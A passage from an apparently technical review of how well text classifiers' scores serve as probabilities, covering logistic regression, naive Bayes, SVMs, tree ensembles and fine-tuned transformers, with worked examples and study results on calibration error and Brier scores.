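A logistic regression can be well calibrated and still give individual texts scores that are far from their true probabilities. In *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) simulated 20,000 documents of about 200 words each from a mixture of 20 topics, so they knew the true probability of every label. The scores of a logistic regression differed from the true probabilities by 0.127 on average, compared with 0.202 for a constant prediction. Yet its calibration error, measured as the largest mismatch over any range of scores, was only 0.008. This is because training matches the scores to label frequencies among documents with a similar weighted sum of words, and such documents can have quite different true probabilities. Gao and colleagues also proved that when texts almost never repeat, no test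 on a validation sample can reliably distinguish scores that equal the true individual probabilities from scores that are far from them, so calibration is the most an evaluator can check without further assumptions.

#### Too many words for too few texts

The balance property concerns the training data. On new texts, logistic regression tends to be overconfident. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that this happens even when the labels follow a true logistic model. They assumed normally distributed features and no penalty on the weights. If the number of features d and the number of examples n both grow while d/n stays at a small constant, every score above 0.5 is too high and every score below 0.5 is too low. The error is roughly proportional to d/n.

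Noise in the estimated weights makes high scores too high. Some texts score 0.9 only because their words happen to have weights that are too large, which lowers the share of texts with that score that are relevant. The estimated weights are also too large overall. In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the results closely matched the theory. For weights of the size used there, an approximate solution of the formula puts the error at a score of 0.9 at about 1 percentage point with 100 examples per feature, and at more than 10 points with 10 examples per feature.

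Text classifiers often have far fewer examples than that. With 5,000 labelled passages and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a classifier has four features per example, and some combination of words will usually separate the relevant training passages perfectly from the rest. The log loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimize it. If training stops at very large weights, nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues tested their theory on simulated numbers and images, not on word counts, so the error may be larger or smaller for text.

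#### Penalties and class weights

The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. L2 regularisation subtracts α Σ_j w_j² from the log-likelihood, which changes the condition for each weight to

Σ_i (y_i − p_i) x_ij = 2α w_j

With the penalty, training texts that contain a word with a positive weight get scores that are too low on average. Suppose a word occurs in 100 texts, 80 of them relevant, and is missing from another 100, 20 of them relevant. Without a penalty, the word's weight is 2.77, and the model scores texts with the word 0.8 and texts without it 0.2. With α = 4.8 and no penalty on the intercept, the weight is half as large and the scores are 0.67 and 0.33. The mean score is still 0.5, but the model is underconfident.

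A penalty can cancel the overconfidence that comes from having too many features, or it can overcorrect and make the classifier underconfident. Bai and colleagues note that the penalty strength that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration. Developers who tune the penalty strength for accuracy or F1, which combines precision and recall, may therefore get poorly calibrated scores.

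Class weights cause a larger and more predictable error. When few training texts are relevant, developers often multiply the loss on those texts so that both classes count equally. At 5% prevalence, the factor is 95/5 = 19. The model then fits odds that are 19 times too high, so a text with a true probability of 0.05 gets a score of 0.5, and one at 0.3 gets 0.89. If the model otherwise fits well, subtracting ln 19 ≈ 2.9 from every logit removes this error, as in the correction for a change in prevalence.

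### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in relevant and in non-relevant texts and multiplies the ratios:

odds of relevance = prior odds × Π_w [P(w | relevant) / P(w | not relevant)]

The multiplication is correct only if, within each class, the presence of one word doesn't change the probability of another. This assumption is often false in real text. For example, "Los" and "Angeles" nearly always appear together in English.

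Suppose half of all texts are relevant and "Angeles" is three times as common in relevant texts as in the others. A text that contains "Angeles" then has odds of relevance of 3, or a probability of 0.75. If "Los" appears in exactly the same texts, it has the same ratio but adds no information. Naive Bayes still multiplies the two ratios, which gives odds of 9, or a probability of 0.90. With five words that always occur together, the odds are 3⁵ = 243 and the probability is 0.996, but the true probability is still 0.75. Naive Bayes inflates evidence against relevance in the same way, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Longer texts usually contain more overlapping evidence, which makes their scores more extreme.

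Logistic regression avoids this problem because it fits all the weights jointly. If two words always occur together, only the sum of their weights affects the loss, and training brings that sum to ln 3.

Repeated counting can also put texts in the wrong order. Suppose a text contains the five linked words and one independent word that is nine times as common in non-relevant texts. Its true odds of relevance are 3/9, a probability of 0.25, but naive Bayes computes odds of 243/9 = 27, a probability of 0.96. A second text whose only informative word has a ratio of 3 correctly gets 0.75. The text less likely to be relevant ranks higher, and no correction that uses only the score and preserves its order can fix this. Leathart, Frank and colleagues address such errors in *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) by fitting different corrections for different regions of the input.

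*Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (Nguyen and O'Connor, 2015) provides the clearest evidence from real text. Nguyen and O'Connor trained naive Bayes and L2-regularised logistic regression to predict whether a tweet had contained a smiley, using only the presence or absence of each word. The training, development and test sets each held 100,000 tweets, half of them with a smiley. Naive Bayes had a slightly higher F1 (73.8% against 72.9%), but its calibration error was 0.105, against 0.041 for logistic regression. Calibration error here is the root mean squared gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, measured over bins of 5,000 tweets. The observed frequency in each bin has a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points, so chance explains little of the difference.

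Both models gave scores that were too low at the bottom of the range and too high at the top, and the errors were larger for naive Bayes. Bai and colleagues predict this direction of error for logistic regression, but the test tweets were also a year newer than the training tweets, which could have contributed. Tweets are short and leave less room for repeated evidence than articles or legal documents do, so the gap between the two models may well be wider on long texts.

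### Support vector machines

A support vector machine is trained to find the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest possible margin. Its score f is positive on the relevant side and negative on the other, and its absolute value grows with distance from the boundary. The score has no upper or lower limit, so it cannot be a probability. Because of the training loss, simply rescaling it to the range from 0 to 1 does not make it one.

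With labels coded as y = +1 and y = −1, the standard hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yf). Consider a group of texts that the model cannot tell apart, a share p of which are relevant. For f between −1 and 1, their average loss is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 + f) = 1 + f(1 − 2p)

When the probability of relevance p is above 0.5, a support vector machine's expected hinge loss is lowest at a score of f = 1. The best score is therefore the same for a group with 60% relevant texts as for one with 99%, whereas under log loss the best logits would be 0.4 and 4.6. A real support vector machine with word features cannot set each group's score separately, so its scores vary and usually increase with the probability of relevance. But training does not tie a score of 0.7 to any particular frequency of relevant texts.

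A common shortcut for turning the scores of a support vector machine (SVM) into probabilities is to rescale them with (f − min)/(max − min). If the scores run from −3 to 2, a text exactly on the decision boundary gets 0.6. If the collection also includes one text with a score of −5, the same boundary text gets 0.71. Reliability diagrams of rescaled scores typically have an S shape. Texts with fairly high scores are relevant more often than their rescaled scores indicate, and those with fairly low scores less often. The scikit-learn documentation attributes this to the fact that SVM training concentrates on difficult examples near the boundary. Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid to the scores of labelled examples, was designed for this problem.

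### Boosted trees and random forests

Boosting trains a sequence of small models, usually decision trees, each giving more weight to the examples that the previous models got wrong. In AdaBoost, the original version, each tree h_t votes +1 or −1, and the ensemble's score F is the sum of these votes weighted by α_t. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana examined the weighted share of positive votes as a probability estimate in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012, first presented in 2005).

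AdaBoost's weighted share of positive votes is misleading as a probability because its loss is lowest when F, the weighted sum of the votes, equals half the log odds. An F of 1.1 should therefore correspond to a probability of σ(2.2) = 0.90, but if the weights α_t add up to 5.5, the share of positive votes is only (1 + 1.1/5.5)/2 = 0.60. AdaBoost also reduces the margin on easy examples to increase it on hard ones, which pulls the vote shares further towards 0.5. On one data set, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tracked the scores from 1 to 1,024 rounds of boosting and found that they moved away from 0 and 1 as the rounds increased.

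The correction σ(2F) works only for very simple trees. Averaged over eight data sets, it reduced the log loss by 23% for "stumps", trees with a single split, but increased it by 16% for full trees. Full trees can separate the training examples perfectly, so F becomes very large and the formula returns values close to 0 or 1. Similarly, training with log loss instead of AdaBoost's exponential loss lowered the log loss by 19% for stumps but raised it by 3% for full trees. Fitting a sigmoid on held-out labelled data reduced the log loss by 24% for stumps and 21% for full trees. Boosted trees can therefore be underconfident or overconfident, depending on how developers train them and which output they use.

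Random forests train many trees on random samples of the data and average their predictions. Suppose a passage has no chance of being relevant, but 50 of 500 trees wrongly predict 1 because of noise in their samples, while the rest predict 0. The average is 0.10. No tree can predict below 0 to offset these errors, and scores near 1 are pulled down in the same way. The effect is strong in random forests because each split considers only a random subset of the features, so the trees differ more. In scikit-learn's demonstration, the scores cluster around 0.2 and 0.9 and almost never come close to 0 or 1.

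Logistic regression is the best calibrated model in that demonstration, but the synthetic data follow a linear rule that suits logistic regression and include redundant features that hurt naive Bayes. The demonstration illustrates the mechanisms well but is weak evidence about how the models compare on real data.

### How much recalibration improves each model

If a model's scores improve a lot after recalibration on held-out labels, the original scores were poor probabilities. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared the squared error of ten learning methods before and after recalibration, which they fitted on 1,000 examples. Gao and colleagues compared five methods on two data sets before and after isotonic recalibration, fitted on 2,000 examples, but measured the average loss from decisions. They predicted "positive" whenever the score was at least p, and assigned a loss of p to each false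 positive and 1 − p to each false negative.

| Model | Fall in decision cost (Gao and colleagues) | Gain in squared error (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 20% | large |
| Boosted trees | 12% | large |
| Naive Bayes | 3–5% | large |
| Random forest | 3–5% | small |
| Logistic regression | about 0% | little |

The two studies agree on every model except naive Bayes, but they are not independent, because Gao and colleagues took both of their data sets from the earlier study. Gao and colleagues also describe their experiments as exploratory. The 20% figure for support vector machines partly measures how bad the starting scores were. Both studies produced those scores by rescaling the margins to between 0 and 1 with the minimum-and-maximum method described above, which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana call poor and used only as a baseline.

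A model that gains little from recalibration can still give less useful probabilities than other models. In the larger study, random forests, neural networks and bagged trees (averages of trees trained on random samples) had the lowest squared errors before recalibration, and boosted trees had the lowest after it. Logistic regression needed little recalibration but was in neither group, because squared error also depends on how well a model separates the classes, and a linear model does this less well when features interact.

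None of the data in the table are text. The eight data sets in the larger study cover census records, forest cover, numerical descriptions of printed letters, aerial images of crops, particle physics and medicine. Later work often builds on the same evidence. For example, Leathart and colleagues tested naive Bayes, support vector machines and two kinds of boosted trees because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found them especially prone to poor probabilities. The closest of their 32 data sets to a text collection is a set of 4,601 emails, each reduced to 57 numbers. *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, an early paper, found a significant improvement from correcting naive Bayes, but its data came from a fundraising contest.

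Only naive Bayes and logistic regression were tested on text. The tweet comparison covers both, while the simulated documents cover only logistic regression. The 3–5% gain for naive Bayes probably underestimates the gain on text, because it comes from two data sets with 14 and 54 features, while a text classifier may use tens of thousands of words, many of which occur together. For support vector machines and tree ensembles, the same kinds of error should appear with word counts, because they result from the loss function and from averaging, but the sizes of the errors may differ.

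## How well fine-tuned transformer classifiers are calibrated

A fine-tuned transformer classifier is a pretrained transformer encoder, such as BERT, with one new layer on top. Developers train both together on labelled texts. The new layer is a logistic regression that uses the encoder's output as features, so its scores can be overconfident for some of the same reasons as those of a logistic regression on word counts. Their overconfidence varies widely. For the base version of BERT, two papers from 2020 report calibration errors between 2.5% and 11.6%, both on test texts from the same source as the training texts.

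### What a softmax output contains

For each class k, the last layer returns a logit z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

With two classes, this is the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. The largest of the probabilities is the classifier's confidence.

Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into hockey, space and motorcycles. A post with logits of 4, 1 and 0 gets a probability of 0.94 for hockey. A cake recipe with logits of −6, −9 and −10 gets the same 0.94, although all three of its logits are low. The three probabilities must add to 1, so the classifier cannot return a low probability for every class.

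A relevance classifier with a single sigmoid output has no signal for unfamiliar text. It is trained only on texts labelled relevant or non-relevant, and nothing in the training moves the logit of an unfamiliar text towards 0, which would give a score near 0.5 that could be read as uncertainty.

In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT with more extensive pretraining, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They also tested it on unrelated Wikipedia text. Throughout training, its average confidence was higher on the Wikipedia text than on Quora questions, and after three passes over the training data it was close to 100%.

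RoBERTa was better calibrated before fine-tuning. Pretraining teaches it to fill in hidden words, and its probabilities for those words had an ECE of 3.9% on Wikipedia text with 15% of the words hidden and 4.3% with half of them hidden. He et al. attribute the change to forgetting. They argue that fine-tuning moves the vectors of texts from different sources closer together, so the last layer can no longer separate them. To test this, they kept training the model on hidden words during fine-tuning, with the original model's predictions as the target. On pairs of tweets, which the question classifier had not been trained on, this reduced the ECE from 10.1% to 1.3%.

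### How training produces overconfidence

Fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which is log loss extended to several classes. With two classes, the loss for a text is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. As m grows, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class, and this rate never reaches zero. Even after the classifier labels every training text correctly, training can therefore keep reducing the loss by enlarging the logits, which changes no predicted label. The same can happen in a logistic regression with too many word features for its number of training texts.

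Suppose, for example, that all margins have the same size and the classifier is right about every training text but only 90% of validation texts, which are labelled texts held back from training.

| Size of margin | Confidence | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy | Validation ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 90% | 17% |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% | 0% |
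| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 90% | 9% |

The training loss falls from row to row, while the validation loss falls and then rises. In this example, the slope of the validation loss is the confidence minus the accuracy, so the loss is lowest where confidence equals accuracy. A developer who watches only the accuracy has no reason to stop training at that point.

Margins in real classifiers differ from text to text, and training changes more than their size, so stopping at the lowest validation loss doesn't guarantee calibration, though there is a general argument that it helps. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model's confidence is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would reduce its test loss. For example, if a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence in those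 cases would reduce the loss. They then assume that pretraining leaves large language models with no such easy improvements to make. The same assumption is plausible for a classifier stopped near its lowest validation loss. It is much less plausible after ten passes over a few thousand texts, when the training loss may still be falling but the validation loss may not.

The most direct test used a generative language model rather than an encoder. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) adapted a Llama model with one billion parameters to five text classification tasks, using between 32 and 2,464 labelled texts. They used low-rank adapters, which keep the pretrained weights fixed and add the product of two small trained matrices to some of them. In one version, they trained until the training loss stopped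 improving. In another, they first used 30% of the texts to find the number of steps with the lowest validation loss, then trained on all the texts for that number of steps. The second version consistently had lower cross-entropy on test texts, so the extra training in the first had made the probabilities worse. The extra training did not increase classification errors, and often slightly reduced them.

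### Conflicting results from 2017 to 2020

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) started the modern debate when it found that deep networks for image recognition are often overconfident and that larger networks tend to be worse calibrated. It attributed this to over-parameterisation, meaning that the networks have so many weights that they can fit their training labels almost perfectly. If that explanation is right, BERT, with 110 million parameters, should be badly calibrated after fine-tuning.

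Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (SNLI), recognising Quora questions with the same meaning (QQP), and choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence (SWAG). They tested each classifier on held-out data from the same source and on a dataset from a different source. Their baselines were two smaller neural networks without a pretrained encoder: DA, with 382,000 parameters, and ESIM, with 4 million. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percent, calculated by comparing confidence with accuracy.

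| Test data | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| MNLI (new source) | 8.8 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| QQP (same source) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Pairs of tweets (new source) | 9.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| SWAG (same source) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| HellaSWAG (new source) | 40.4 | 19.6 | 12.6 | 11.9 |

Desai and Durrett report in their abstract that the pretrained encoders' calibration error out of domain can be as much as 3.5 times lower than the baselines'. This ratio matches one comparison, RoBERTa against ESIM on MNLI. On tweets, the encoders had no clear advantage, and on SNLI both small baseline networks were better calibrated than BERT and RoBERTa. But the encoders were more accurate in all six tests, so the results contradict the idea that a larger model must be worse calibrated.

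In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reported that BERT was severely miscalibrated after fine-tuning to sort newsgroup posts, scientific articles and Yahoo Answers questions by topic. They used two versions of each dataset, and the ECE on test texts from the same source ranged from 6.7% for scientific articles to 11.6% for newsgroup posts. On 15 newsgroups, BERT was more accurate than a small convolutional network (87.4% against 83.9%) but had a higher ECE (9.5% against 4.0%). Kong and colleagues attributed the miscalibration to over-parameterisation, as Guo and colleagues had.

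### Why the two 2020 studies differ

Model size cannot explain the two papers' conflicting findings on BERT, since both used its base version. Their training data and training length differed greatly.

| | Desai and Durrett | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts or pairs | 73,547–549,368 | 7,010–22,552 |
| Classes or options | 2–4 | 8–134 |
| Maximum passes over the data | 3 | 5 or 10 |
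| Accuracy of BERT, same source | 79–90% | 72–87% |
| ECE of BERT, same source | 2.5–2.7% | 6.7–11.6% |

Kong and colleagues' tasks were harder on average, but difficulty does not fully explain the difference in calibration. BERT had an accuracy of 79.4% on both SWAG and the scientific articles with 134 topics, yet its ECE was 2.5% on SWAG and 6.7% on the articles.

Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points on average. If all of the measured calibration error is overconfidence, BERT reached between 12% and 28% of the maximum possible overconfidence on Desai and Durrett's three tasks, and between 33% and 75% on Kong and colleagues' six. Differences in accuracy therefore do not explain the disagreement between the two studies.

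The rising logits suggest that the main difference is how often training repeats the same few texts. Desai and Durrett also stopped training when validation results stopped improving. But neither paper varied these conditions one at a time, and the number of classes could also matter.

In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten passes on three collections, with either all the training texts or 10% of them. With less data, the ECE rose from 2.4% to 4.1% for short questions, from 4.1% to 7.4% for film reviews and from 9.5% to 11.4% for newsgroup posts. The type of text mattered at least as much as the amount, since the ECE for newsgroup posts with about 9,000 training texts was more than twice that for questions with about 500.

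The question classifier also shows how a low ECE can mislead. Trained on all the data, it got 2.6% of the test questions wrong and had an ECE of 2.4%, close to the 2.6% it would have had if it were fully confident in every answer. Its ECE was low because it made few mistakes, but its confidence gave almost no warning of them.

Small training sets alone may not cause overconfidence. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders with generative classifiers, which model the texts as well as the labels, as naive Bayes does. The training sets ranged from 128 texts to the full data. On film reviews with five possible ratings, the encoders were well calibrated at every training set size. A model trained to fill in hidden words, including the label, reached similar calibration only with a lot of data.

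Kasa and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, so the result does not carry over directly to pretrained encoders. An encoder that starts from random weights can learn little from 128 texts, so its scores may stay near the class frequencies, which would make them calibrated but not useful. A pretrained encoder can fit a few hundred texts much more closely. Larger models in the study were calibrated no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' results for images.

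### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters train far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, so one might expect them to limit overconfidence. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared the two methods for RoBERTa on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. The table shows the ECE in percent for five of these tasks.

| Task | Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank adapters |
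|---|---|---|---|
| Does a text contain the answer to a question? (QNLI) | 105,000 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 3,700 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 10.4 | 12.4 |

Adapters had lower error in three tasks and higher error in two. QNLI is the only task where the difference is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. Trojan and Gebala conclude that the effect depends on the task.

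Full fine-tuning produced a poorly calibrated classifier on QNLI, the task closest to relevance scoring. The classifier mislabeled 7.4% of the test pairs and had an ECE of 7.2%, so its confidence must have been close to 100% almost everywhere, including on pairs it got wrong. A search engine that used these scores as probabilities would have treated nearly every decision as certain. This happened despite 105,000 training examples, which counts against the idea that only small datasets lead to overconfidence.

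He et al. found a similarly mixed pattern on Desai and Durrett's tasks. Adapters reduced the ECE from 2.2% to 1.3% on SNLI and from 2.4% to 1.1% on QQP, but raised it from 1.4% to 5.1% on SWAG. Accuracy fell by two to four percentage points on all three. Together with the overconfidence that Estienne et al. observed after long training, these results suggest that developers cannot rely on adapters to produce calibrated scores. They still have to choose when to stop training and then measure the calibration.

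### Loss functions, class weights and rare labels

If overconfidence comes from cross-entropy rewarding ever larger logits, a loss that rewards them less, such as the Brier score, should reduce it. When the correct class has a probability of 0.99, the slope of the log loss with respect to the margin is 0.01, but the slope of the Brier score is only about 0.0002. Kim and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the training data with the Brier score instead of cross-entropy. The ECE fell from 2.4% to 1.8% for questions, from 4.1% to 3.0% for film reviews and from 9.5% to 7.1% for newsgroup posts, while accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. This supports the explanation, although most of the calibration error remained.

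Label smoothing changes the training targets. In Desai and Durrett's version, the correct class has a target of 0.9 instead of 1, and the other classes share the remaining 0.1. For RoBERTa, this reduced the ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1%, but raised it from 1.8% to 8.8% on SWAG, the source of the training data. Smoothing lowers confidence whether or not the text is familiar, so it improves calibration only where the classifier was overconfident.

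Focal loss reduces the weight of texts that the classifier already gets right with high confidence. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct answer. With γ = 2, a text with p = 0.6 keeps 16% of its loss and one with p = 0.99 keeps 0.01%. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, tested it on news articles, each of which can have several of 103 topics. The classifier has a separate sigmoid for each topic, so each score estimates the probability that the topic applies. As in relevance scoring, the correct answer is usually no.

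Henning and colleagues calculate the calibration error separately for each topic, put positive and negative predictions in different bins, and weight all bins equally, so that the many easy negatives do not hide errors. Their percentages, shown for BERT in the table, therefore cannot be compared with an ordinary ECE. "Frequent" topics have at least 1,000 training texts and "rare" ones fewer than 100.

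| Training method | All topics | Frequent | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 7.8 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Focal loss | 5.4 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Extra copies of texts with rare topics | 9.4 | 5.1 | 11.8 |
| Higher weight on positives, by topic frequency | 14.8 | 6.3 | 20.4 |

Focal loss improved calibration and slightly improved classification. As in logistic regression, giving positives extra weight made the scores less reliable, especially for rare topics. Methods that developers use to find more rare items can therefore make the scores for those items the least reliable.

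Henning and colleagues also compared BERT with two large language models of about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, whose prompts included similar labelled articles as examples. On a sample of 5,000 test articles, BERT with focal loss was better calibrated on topics of high and medium frequency. Fine-tuned classifiers were up to 10,000 times faster. Both advantages depend on having enough labelled data to fine-tune an encoder.

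### Texts from another source

A relevance classifier often has to score texts from sources that were not in its training data. The best recent evidence on this comes from emotion classification. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to label social media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They used ten datasets in five languages and tested each classifier both on the dataset it was trained on and on the others.

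| Encoder | ECE, same dataset | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| tabularisai | 12.9% | 22.6% |
| XLM-EMO | 13.4% | 19.5% |

Even on familiar data, the calibration error was about five times as high as in Desai and Durrett's experiments. Some of the training sets were small, with fewer than 1,500 texts, which fits the pattern of the earlier studies. Some test sets were also small, which tends to inflate the ECE of every system, but decision models tested on the same texts had an ECE of only 8.8% to 9.8%.

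The encoders' logits were far too large, and the best correction divided them by 2.8 on average. In a two-class problem, logits that are 2.8 times too large turn a probability of 0.84 into 0.99. Piccolo and colleagues had used class weights in training, but removing their effect left the calibration unchanged, so the weights did not cause the large logits here.

On familiar data, the decision models were better calibrated than the encoders, but the two groups' Brier scores did not differ significantly because the encoders' higher accuracy made up for their overconfidence. On other datasets, the encoders' Brier scores were clearly worse.

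These results concern new sources with the same four labels. The problem is harder when the correct label is not among the classes. Kong and colleagues trained BERT on 15 newsgroups and tested it on posts from five others. BERT was often highly confident about these posts, even though every label it could assign was wrong. An evaluator with labelled data only from the training source cannot detect either problem.

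### Low calibration error and shortcut cues

A classifier can also have a low ECE because it relies on words that happen to predict the label in a particular dataset. Bihani and Rayz, in *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), examined this in five fine-tuned language models, including BERT and RoBERTa. For each prediction, they identified the three words or word pieces that contributed most. They called the prediction shortcut-based if these were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset.

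On AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, all five models had an ECE of about 1%, but 92% to 97% of their predictions were shortcut-based. Bihani and Rayz conclude that models that look better calibrated tend to rely more on shortcuts. Their data more clearly support a weaker claim, that ECE does not measure how much a model relies on shortcuts. For example, DeBERTa had an ECE of 3% both for classifying questions, where 95% of its predictions were shortcut-based, and for classifying emotions in tweets, where 75% were.

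The definition of a shortcut is also broad. Words such as "President" and "Minister" count as shortcuts for the topic "World", although they are reasonable evidence for it. Bihani and Rayz acknowledge this but point out that the models relied on such words even when they led to the wrong topic.

Calibration depends on the pool of passages, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut can be calibrated on one pool and miscalibrated on another. Suppose 90% of the training passages that contain a number are relevant to a "how many" question. A classifier that scores all such passages 0.9 is calibrated on them, even if it ignores what the numbers refer to. If a search engine then supplies only passages that contain numbers, and 30% of them are relevant, the classifier still scores each one 0.9.

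## Comparing an encoder's calibration with a classical classifier's

Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model most directly in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*. They fine-tuned small and large language models to classify texts and compared their confidence with that of logistic regression, which they describe as a well-calibrated baseline. The transformers classified better but were markedly overconfident. They still sometimes appeared better calibrated than logistic regression when measured by ECE and the Brier score. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' accuracy. When a model is almost always right, nearly all the predictions being averaged are correct, so its confidence in the few wrong ones has little effect on the score.

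### The same ECE from very different models

Suppose a transformer and a logistic regression classify the same 1,000 texts. The transformer gives every prediction a confidence of 0.99 and gets 97% of them right. The logistic regression gives 500 predictions a confidence of 0.93 and gets 95% of those right. It gives the other 500 a confidence of 0.63 and gets 65% of those right.

| | Transformer | Logistic regression |
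|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.030 | 0.138 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| AUC of confidence (correct against wrong predictions) | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Both models have an ECE of 0.02 because their confidence is off by 2 percentage points everywhere. But the transformer's confidence is as high on its wrong predictions as on its right ones, so that confidence can't be used to choose which predictions to check. The logistic regression makes 175 of its 200 errors on the 500 texts where its confidence is low.

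The transformer is still the better choice for most purposes. If a reviewer has time to check 500 texts, checking the logistic regression's low-confidence half leaves 25 errors in the rest, while checking 500 of the transformer's predictions at random leaves about 15. The transformer has a better Brier score for this reason, which is appropriate for a measure of overall quality. The score is of little use for judging calibration here, since removing the 2-point calibration error would improve either model's score by only 0.0004.

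The transformer is overconfident by 2 points. The problem is clearer as a share of the maximum possible overconfidence, which equals the model's error rate of 3 points. That share is two thirds, and it would be 0 for a perfectly calibrated model of any accuracy.

A less accurate model can have a better Brier score than a more accurate one. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of large language models, the most accurate model answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, but another model had the best Brier score, 0.103. One human tester scored almost as well, at 0.105, with an accuracy of only 70.5%. Reporting low confidence in guesses can make up for many wrong answers.

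### Does the Balanced Brier Score reward calibration?

Fonseca and colleagues propose the Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of correct and incorrect predictions within each confidence bin. The transformers appear much more poorly calibrated on this score than on the usual measures.

In the simplest version of this idea, an evaluator averages the squared errors of the correct predictions in a bin, does the same for the incorrect ones, and gives the two averages equal weight. If every prediction in the bin has confidence c and a share a of them are correct, the two scores are

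ordinary Brier score = a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c²

balanced version = ½(1 − c)² + ½c²

The ordinary score is lowest when the model is calibrated (c = a). The balanced version no longer contains a and is lowest at c = 0.5, whatever the accuracy. The next table applies both scores to the example. In the corrected models, confidence equals accuracy in every bin, at 0.97 for the transformer and at 0.95 and 0.65 for the logistic regression.

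| | Ordinary Brier score | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.0295 | 0.490 |
| Transformer, corrected | 0.0291 | 0.471 |
| Logistic regression | 0.1379 | 0.351 |
| Logistic regression, corrected | 0.1375 | 0.363 |
| Either model with all confidences set to 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.250 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster does not get the best possible balanced score. The best score goes to a model that always reports 0.5 and has no information about its own errors. The corrected transformer scores worse than the corrected logistic regression, although both are perfectly calibrated. Correcting the logistic regression makes its balanced score worse because the correction raises its confidence.

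Milder weights have the same flaw to a lesser degree. If an error counts w times as much as a correct prediction, a model with accuracy a gets its best score by reporting a confidence of a/[a + w(1 − a)]. For a model that is right 97% of the time and w = 5, this is 0.87. Any fixed extra weight on errors penalizes an accurate model for justified confidence, so a poor balanced score is not enough to show that a transformer is miscalibrated. The calibration curves that Fonseca and colleagues examined are better evidence because they compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level. These curves also show that the transformers are overconfident.

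A weighted Brier score still gives the true probability the best expected score if the weights depend on the decision threshold and not on whether the prediction was correct. The ordinary Brier score is equivalent to the average loss from decisions over all thresholds between 0 and 1, weighted equally. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes weights that reflect the harms and benefits of clinical decisions. For a document reviewer who considers missing a relevant document nine times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, most of the weight would go to thresholds near 0.1.

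### Comparing models at equal accuracy

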